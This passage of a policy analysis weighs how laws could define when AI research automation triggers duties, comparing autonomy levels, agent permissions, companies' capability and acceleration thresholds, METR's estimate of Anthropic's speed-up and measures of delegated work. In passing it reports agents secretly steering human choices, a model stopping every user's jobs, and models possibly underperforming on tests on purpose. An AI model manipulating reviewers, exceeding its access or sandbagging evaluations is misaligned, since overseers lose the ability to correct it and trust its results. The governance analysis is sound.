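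They plot automation level along the bottom of a chart and permissions up the side. The risk of losing control is most severe in the top right corner, where both are high. To show how much agents can differ on these measures, they compare one that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could design new kinds of model and work on the alignment of later ones. The first agent might do its whole job alone and still affect only how efficiently models run. The automated researcher could affect how the company trains and tests the next model.

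The chart is illustrative, and its vertical axis has no unit. Computing power can be counted in chip-hours, but nobody has shown how many chip-hours are as risky as permission to edit a safety test. A legislator would do better to list the permissions that matter than to combine them into a score.

### Uses A to E on both measures

The permissions in this table are typical for each use, and a company could grant others.

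| Use | Automation level | May read | May change | May run without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff assistant | AL0 or AL1 | Staff documents | Nothing | Nothing |
| B: code completion | AL2 | The code an engineer has open | Nothing until the engineer accepts | Nothing |
| C: coding agent | AL3 or AL4 | Code for its assignment | Its own copy of the code | Tests of that code |
| D: agents that run experiments | AL4, or AL5 for choosing experiments | Research code and earlier results | Experimental code | Experiments within a budget |
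| E: agents that choose the research | AL5 | Most research code and results | Training code and data | Training runs |

The staff assistant is rated AL1 only when a researcher uses it for research, for example to tidy a summary of results. Explaining the travel policy isn't a research task, so the scale doesn't apply to it.

Use D already exists in some form. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. Use E seems further off. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

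### Where a legal line could fall

A line at AL4 would cover uses D and E, and use C whenever the assignment is broad. AL4 includes work that a person supervises and approves, and Anthropic already puts about a quarter of its AI research and development work at that level, so the line would cover a lot of supervised coding. That breadth may be acceptable for a reporting duty, but it would make the line a poor basis for a ban or a licence.

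Raising the line to AL5 would leave out use C and most of use D. A developer could also easily avoid the higher line by adding one approval step to a task, which would return the task to AL4.

Alternatively, the law could apply when a system can start a training run above a certain size without a person's specific approval. The word "specific" matters for use D, because a manager who approves a budget for 500 experiments and lets the agents choose them has not approved any particular run. The law would therefore cover use D whenever its experiments include training runs above that size. Without the word "specific", approving the budget at the start of the month might be enough to take the agents outside the law.

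This line is easier to check than an automation level, because the company's computing systems record who or what started each run. It also doesn't cover the coding agent unless someone widens its permissions. But it would miss research that needs no large training run, such as finding better tools and instructions for an existing model. A researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) made the general point that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. The quote comes from a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger.

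A list of decisions reserved for people would reduce this weakness. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model internally or externally, and weakening oversight of agents. A law could apply to any system that can make one of these decisions without a person. Companies haven't settled on such a list. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which ones, so legislators would have no established industry practice to copy.

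The three cases below are harder than uses A to E because autonomy, permissions and real human control do not vary together. The table shows how they are classified under each line.

| Legal line | Highly autonomous, few permissions | Weakly autonomous, many permissions | Approval that has become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL4 or above | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| AL5 only | Covered | Missed | Missed if graders accept the approval as real |
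| Can start sizeable training runs without specific human approval | Missed | Covered | Missed unless the law defines approval |
| Both AL4 and that permission | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the law defines approval |
| Either AL4 or that permission | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### A highly autonomous agent with few permissions

An agent might read published papers, choose its own questions and write research proposals, but be unable to run code, use computing power beyond what it needs to run itself, or send messages to other systems. Such an agent is at AL5 for the task of deciding what to study, so both automation lines cover it, but the training-run line doesn't.

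An agent that can only produce text may still need to be included, because Stix and colleagues count people who take directions from an AI system among the means by which it can act. If a research team runs every experiment the agent proposes, the agent is directing how the team's computing power is used, even though it has no permission to use any itself. Its low permissions are reassuring only as long as the team sometimes rejects a proposal for its own reasons.

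### A weakly autonomous agent with many permissions

An assistant could do only what an engineer tells it, one command at a time, but hold administrator credentials that let it delete saved versions of a model, switch off monitoring and launch training runs. Because the engineer directs and reviews the work, the assistant is at AL2, and a threshold based on automation would not cover it.

A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped every user's jobs. The misread instruction affected other users because the model was able to stop their jobs. Automation levels measure who directs the work, but this agent's mistakes would do just as much harm under close direction.

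The training-run line covers the assistant because no technical control stops it from starting a run that nobody asked for. A company could avoid this by making the assistant's credentials valid only for the command the engineer has just given. That would be a good outcome because it would also make the assistant safer.

A law that required both AL4 and the permission would miss this agent and the previous one, while a law that required either would cover both agents and much of the supervised coding in use C. This breadth is a small drawback if the duty is only a short entry in a report. For stricter duties, a drafter could use the permission alone as the trigger and have developers report the automation level. This would be closer to the RAND idea that autonomy affects how much oversight an agent needs.

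### Approval that has become a formality

The third case is use D with an approval step. The agents propose experiments but cannot start one until a researcher clicks a button. If they make 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, one researcher has 72 seconds for each. After a few weeks of good results, she may stop reading the proposals, though the permission records would still show that a person approved every run.

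Pistillo and colleagues argue that people in charge tend to ratify what their agents propose, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal from real authority in organisations in 1997. They also cite a recent Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. Some of those people might have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure how far the agents swayed them. It does suggest that a person's approval is weak evidence that the person made the decision.

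Even a conscientious reviewer has no basis for refusing a proposal they can't follow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* discusses a critical level of human understanding below which oversight stops being meaningful. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over those processes.

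An AL4 line works well here because AL4 already assumes that a person approves the output, so agents are covered whether or not that approval is real. Lines that depend on the absence of approval need to define approval. A statute could require that a named person approve the particular action, with enough time and information to judge it and the authority to refuse. It should say "person" because developers increasingly use AI agents to review other agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Those reviews look for misbehaviour and are separate from approving experiments, but the pressure on reviewers' time is similar.

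Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the approval itself. The company would mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones reviewers reject. If it planted 40 in a year and reviewers rejected 10, they would have approved three quarters of them. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

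The test has limits, because reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, and the company chooses how obvious the flaws are. A low override rate would still be useful evidence that agents with an approval step on paper should be treated as if they had none. A regulator could decide that if reviewers miss more than a set share of planted flaws, their approval stops counting and the system falls under the rule until the company repairs the review.

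## Thresholds based on capability or on faster progress

A rule about permissions or approvals works only if someone examines how the company uses its agents. AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly mark the start of research automation with capability or acceleration thresholds instead. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, even if nobody asks it to. An acceleration threshold depends on how much AI has sped up AI progress, whichever tools were responsible.

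Such thresholds already have some legal force. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with the framework containing those thresholds. But developers choose the thresholds, and the law doesn't specifically require one for AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' published policies and found that only six covered automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

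### The wording of the three main frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. The framework's leading sign of this is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and its lagging sign is a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

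As METR quotes it, OpenAI's framework requires security controls on a High model during development and full safeguards before deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". If "deployment" here means external release, only the Critical level would require full safeguards on a model that never leaves the company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for machine-learning research, which version 3.0 (September 2025) calls acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

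Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets its threshold at dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as a two-part test. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

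| Framework | Comparison with human researchers | Comparison with a past rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical, leading sign: better than human research scientists | Critical, lagging sign: five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Automation level: can replace any AI research team at similar cost | Acceleration level: substantially faster than historical rates |
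| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None in the two-part test | Twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

All three companies have changed their wording since 2024. OpenAI used to assess self-improvement under a broader heading, model autonomy. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, concerned a model that *could* accelerate research, and gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. By version 3.0, Google DeepMind had dropped the number and changed this capability threshold to an acceleration threshold, so the level applied only after a model had accelerated research.

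One test in Anthropic's October 2024 policy was a comparison with an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The other was two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. The newer baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is probably harder to double than an average. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but they would also change the meaning of a statute that referred to "the developer's threshold".

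The EU's Code of Practice lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must consider this capability when they identify and analyse a model's risks, but the listing doesn't specify how much automation is too much. Each signatory sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached.

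### What doubling progress would require

The two kinds of comparison can give very different results for the same company. Cotra explains why with a simple model in which overall capability is the product of the computing power a company uses in training and its "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI research directly improves only the multipliers.

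Suppose that, before AI helped, better methods and growth in computing power each contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units a year while computing power grows as before, methods must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. If computing power had contributed only a third of the original progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

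Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve times.

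Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a different indicator, the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. "More than double" is compatible with tenfold, but the gap between the two figures shows how little anyone can infer about progress from output.

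The same model can also be used to estimate how much faster progress would be at OpenAI's High level. If the equivalent of an extra engineer for every researcher doubled the available labour, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Overall progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast if methods had accounted for half of it. A company could therefore pass a threshold based on human researchers long before it came close to doubling its rate of progress.

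Neither kind of threshold separates use A from use E. A capability threshold covers a model that can automate research even when the company uses it only as a staff assistant. It would miss a company that ran thousands of agents, each below the threshold, on research the agents chose themselves. An acceleration threshold might catch that company, but it applies to the company's overall progress rather than to any one use. Ordinary code completion (use B) across a large staff might contribute more to that progress than a small trial of use E.

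### Anthropic's statements before November 2026

Anthropic's public position changed during 2026. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

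Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

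METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 2 November Anthropic filed an amendment to its registration statement for selling shares to the public, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The statement deserves some weight because a company can be liable for misleading investors, but Anthropic did not state that it had crossed the threshold.

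### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three days later. It is the most detailed outside study of whether a developer has crossed such a threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

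METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved shared this judgement.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

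The choice of models also affected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With only public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A regulator relying on public releases might therefore miss an acceleration visible inside the company.

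Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation is a reason to distrust the 1.9 figure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

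An outsider can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and to publish its highest-level conclusions. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through the study.

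The public part of the study makes a substantial acceleration likely, since every method METR used gave a figure above one, but it doesn't establish that the rate has doubled. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to overall capabilities.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, concludes from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that 1.9 is close enough to two and that METR's baseline is the one in the policy.

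### How the baseline and the cause change the answer

Summaries of the study disagree about the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra says the comparison is with the previous twelve months. METR's baseline was the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025. The difference could decide a case under a statute whose threshold is based on faster progress.

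Suppose a capability index rose by 6 points a year from 2022 to early 2024, by 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and by 19 points in the following year. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of the last two, 1.9, matches METR's estimate. The speedup in early 2024 reflects a real change. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

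Progress in the final year is 1.9 times as fast as the later baseline (19 ÷ 10) and about 3.2 times as fast as the earlier one (19 ÷ 6).

The next step is to decide how much of the increase to attribute to AI. The index rose 9 points more in the final year than it would have at the previous rate. If AI caused 80% of that, it added 7.2 points. Adding only those points to the later baseline gives 17.2 ÷ 10, or 1.72. With the earlier baseline, the result is 13.2 ÷ 6, or 2.2. The 2024 jump is not counted as AI's contribution because it came from a new kind of model. If AI caused half of the 9 points, it added 4.5.

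| Baseline | All progress | Only AI's part, at 80% | Only AI's part, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to October 2025 (10 points a year) | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2022 to early 2024 (6 points a year) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.75 |

If the threshold is two, the same year of progress crosses it in two of the six cells. Under its policy, as Cotra summarises it, Anthropic counts all progress and then considers separately whether AI is a plausible cause. That method corresponds to the first column, so the outcome depends on the baseline.

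The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research. Anyone applying the threshold must therefore first decide when that contribution became large, which is close to what the threshold was supposed to determine. If AI was already helping a lot by early 2025, METR's baseline includes some AI-assisted progress and is too high, which would support Cotra's conclusion. If AI mattered little until October 2025, the baseline is about right and the measured ratio stays just under two.

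A drafter might try to avoid the baseline by comparing the final year with what that year would have been without AI, which in the example gives 19 ÷ 11.8, or about 1.6. But nobody can observe the year without AI, so the result would depend entirely on the 80%, METR's least certain figure.

A statute would also have to specify whose progress counts, because an industry can speed up even if none of its companies does. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moved towards ten. An index of the best model from any developer could speed up in the same way if a company that was improving faster took the lead.

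The law should also use fixed baseline dates. If it compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and stayed there would cross the threshold once and then drop back below it, even though AI was still doing as much of the research.

### Whether a court could apply these thresholds

Courts have some experience using an imagined person as a standard. In patent cases, for example, they decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. A court could similarly hear experts on what a mid-career research engineer does and whether a model's help is worth as much. OpenAI's comparison with 2024 would be harder to judge, because by the time of a trial few of its researchers would still work as they did then, and the company would hold most of the records.

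The phrase "any team" in Google DeepMind's automation level is ambiguous. It could mean every team that works on improving AI, in which case a single team whose work a model couldn't do would keep the company below the level. It could also mean any one team, in which case a model that could do the work of a small group tuning existing software might be enough. A company can easily clarify the wording in its own framework, but if a statute used it, the company and the regulator would each argue for the reading that suited them.

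"Substantially" faster than "historical rates" specifies neither an amount nor a period. Anthropic's factor of two is much better in this respect, but a precise number is hard to apply when the measurement is imprecise. METR could suggest in a review that "roughly two" described 1.97 better than "less than two" did, but a judge applying a threshold of two would have to decide that 1.97 was below it.

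The result would then depend heavily on which side has the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, a regulator must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If its main evidence were METR's central estimate of 1.9, the regulator would probably fail to show that progress had doubled. If the law instead required the developer to show that progress had *not* doubled, the developer would probably fail too, because the confidence interval runs up to 2.8. A legislature that wants early warning should put this burden on the developer, which has the data. A legislature that intends to stop a company's research at the threshold should be more cautious, since the same evidence could halt a company whose true figure was 1.5.

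A threshold based on faster progress also needs a standard of proof for whether AI caused the speedup. "Plausibly" due to AI is a low standard that a guess of 80% would easily meet. A requirement that AI be the main cause would be harder to meet, particularly for late 2025, when METR thought other factors had contributed.

Anthropic's test also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet observed. This helps by bringing the duty forward, since establishing an observed rate takes months of data. But experts' expectations have varied widely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer that honestly forecast a speed-up in that range would have had no duty until it had measured the actual rate. Tying the duty to the developer's written internal forecasts would at least give a court a document to examine.

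Capability definitions have precedents in law. Executive Order 14110 covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk, such as designing biological weapons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts definitions that set specific, objective criteria with those that describe the capability in general terms and leave later interpreters to judge. It suggests that specific definitions fit better in regulations, which agencies can update more easily than legislatures can amend statutes.

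The EU's AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training used enough operations. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. A research-automation law could likewise define the capability broadly and presume that a model has it once the developer lets agents based on that model choose and run experiments, as in use D. The developer could rebut the presumption with test results. This would avoid most arguments about mid-career engineers, but only by making the definition depend on use again.

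Naming an index in the law would make an acceleration threshold easier to apply, but companies might then adjust to the index. Without falsifying anything, a developer could retest its 2024 models with better tools, which might raise their scores and so lower its measured speed-up. The retest might even be justified, since METR suspects that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. The law would therefore need to specify which version of the old scores counts.

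### The case for a capability trigger

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that it can apply as soon as a developer finishes training a model, while a trigger based on use applies only once staff start working with it. The developer might need the time in between to tighten security or limit what its agents can do. An acceleration threshold applies later than either, because the model has to do research before it can speed up progress.

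A thief who steals the weights of a model that can automate research gets that capability, whatever the developer used the model for. A duty to protect the weights should therefore start when the model has the capability. This seems to be the strongest argument for capability-based triggers. A trigger based on a list of permissions can't address this risk, because the thief would choose the permissions.

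Capability is also harder to disguise by reorganising work. Adding an approval button to an agent or splitting one research system into four tools does not change what the underlying model can do. If the developer later removes the button, a duty triggered by capability is already in force.

Opponents can reply that a capability trigger covers too much. A bank that trained its own frontier model and used it only to answer staff questions would have the same duties as a company with thousands of research agents. This is acceptable for a duty to protect the weights, because the two models would be equally useful to a thief. It is harder to justify for a duty to report on research agents the bank doesn't have.

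### The problem of testing

The more serious objection is that nobody can measure the capability reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's earlier method ranked tasks by how long they took people and tracked the length of the tasks the best models could complete. That length doubled about every four months. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

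The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can more easily train models on work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than on work such as choosing a research direction.

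These results make it hard to say whether such a model "can do AI research". It might count as an excellent research engineer on the programming tasks but would be a poor one at designing evaluations. If the regulation relied on tasks with checkable answers, a model might pass the threshold well before it could lead research. Requiring good judgement on every task might delay the duty until AI had taken over most of the work. Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up considerably while models still had these weaknesses, so a threshold that required full competence would probably not have been met at that point.

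The developer usually runs the tests, and it has a reason to prefer a low score if a high one triggers legal duties. It could give the model poor tools, stop after a few attempts, or fail to notice that the model was underperforming on purpose. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The other five companies may do this without saying so, but a statute would have to require it.

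An outside reviewer can correct some of this if it gets access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February case rested substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. A reviewer with only the published report could have criticised its reasoning but would have had little means of checking the measurements.

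These weaknesses matter more for some duties than others. An uncertain test is good enough for deciding when a developer must secure a model's weights or report its own estimate of the speed-up, because a false alarm does the company fairly little harm. For those duties, the law could set the threshold low and accept some errors. An order to stop research agents from working needs firmer evidence. Computing records can show whether an agent can start a training run, and this is much easier to prove in court than a twofold speed-up.

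## Measuring the share of work delegated to AI

If a speed-up is too hard to prove, legislators could instead use the delegated share, which is the fraction of a developer's research or engineering work that AI does or leads, by a stated measure. Companies already publish such figures, and a judge could apply a threshold of 50% more easily than one of "dramatically accelerated" progress. But a percentage means little without a specified unit of work and total, and developers have used several of each.

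### Six measures of the same week

Suppose five researchers and their coding agents spend a week on software for training models. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | People | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Merged changes | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Tasks, by who led them | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Working time | 200 hours | 600 hours of running time | 75% |
| Spending | $40,000 in pay | $10,000 in computing | 20% |
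| Decisions about what to try next | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures. Counting lines of code gives the most weight to long, routine additions. Measuring by running time gives a higher share when agents are slow, because an agent that takes ten hours on a job counts ten times as much as one that finishes it in an hour.

The share of decisions made by AI depends on which decisions are counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, found that in a typical session people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. An agent might make dozens of small decisions for every large one a person makes, so counting both would give AI a high share even if people made every important one.

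The total amount of work can also change. Anthropic's study of its own staff found that engineers with AI tools take on tasks they used to neglect. If people do 100 tasks and agents add 50 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 33%, although people have handed over none of their old work. For this reason, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless. This is a good objection to using the share to measure how much work people have handed over, but it is too harsh as a general judgment because the extra 50 tasks may still affect later models.

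### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In June 2026, two news reports on the same Anthropic announcement led with different numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the figure for production code, which runs the company's products and systems. The Decoder used a figure of over 90%, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures were correct, but a law with an 85% threshold would have applied under only one of them.

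OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, compares the running time of agents with the working time of people. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs around the clock adds three a day. Until June, the agents' total was below the human staff's. OpenAI warns that the figures don't cover all agent use and that "researcher" means anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

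OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If a researcher cost the company $2,000 a day, agents would account for 23% of the combined cost of researcher and agents at the median and at least 78% in the top tenth. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than customers pay, which would reduce both shares.

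| Company and date | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (%) | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Production code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | The Decoder |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% | Pistillo and colleagues |
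| Anthropic, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude led | 26% | Pistillo and colleagues |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday | 5.7 | Pistillo and colleagues |

An agent's success rate is different from the share of work delegated to it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. If researchers delegated only one task in ten, a success rate of 46% would mean that agents completed less than 5% of the work.

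### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, applies Epoch AI's automation levels to the company's own work and reports that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. "Leads" means AL4, the level at which a person still supervises and approves the result. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method.

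1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

The judge rated none of the work fully autonomous (AL5), but it rated more than 90% AL3 or higher. So roughly 64% of the work was at AL3, just below the level that counts as AI leading. The two levels differ in whether the AI works under "close direction" or supervision. If the judge had rated a quarter of the AL3 work one level higher, Anthropic would have reported that AI led 42% of the work.

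The estimate relies on Claude to grade work done by Claude. No group of employees could study 15,000 tasks in a reasonable time, and a model probably applies the same standard more evenly than hundreds of people would. Staff surveys can also be unreliable, and METR found that an earlier one at Anthropic was weak evidence. But a model's errors may all go in the same direction. If Claude tends to rate a confident progress note as finished work, it will do so thousands of times, and a larger sample won't help. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's ratings. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as these.

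The records may be a larger source of error than the judge. An agent that edits code leaves a trace of every step, while a researcher who decides to drop an experiment might leave one line in Slack, or nothing. A sample of records therefore probably contains too few of the decisions that people still make, which would make the estimated AI share too high.

The 26% figure also depends on how the categories are weighted. If each of the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. If they were weighted by hours of work, a few large categories, such as writing experimental code, could determine most of the result. The total also combines two kinds of work that Anthropic distinguishes elsewhere, engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research. For example, AI could lead 26% of the total by leading a third of the engineering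 and none of the research.

### Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes tracking automation with fourteen metrics rather than a single number. Some are based on experiments and surveys and others on company records, and the paper argues that each has weaknesses that the others can partly offset. The metrics are meant to track the consequences of automation as well as its extent, particularly the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

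The capital share is the simplest measure to calculate. It is the cost of computing for research and development, divided by all research and development spending. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people. A company can work it out from accounts it already keeps for tax and budgeting, and an auditor could check the result.

But the capital share can also change when the amount of work delegated to AI does not. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on computing for research and $3 billion on pay and everything else, a capital share of 67%. If it adds a training run costing $3 billion, the share rises to 75%, although its agents do no more than before. If the price of computing then halves, the same amount of computing costs $4.5 billion and the share falls to 60%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share alongside a breakdown of computing by purpose, which would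 separate the computing used by agents from that used for training runs.

One proposal is to measure researchers' time with software that uses AI to classify the activity on their screens. The categories include writing code, designing experiments, reading papers, directing AI tools and reviewing their output. A large shift towards the last two would be strong evidence of automation in practice, which a benchmark can't provide. Staff may object to such close monitoring, and the software can't record how hard someone is concentrating or what they think about away from the desk.

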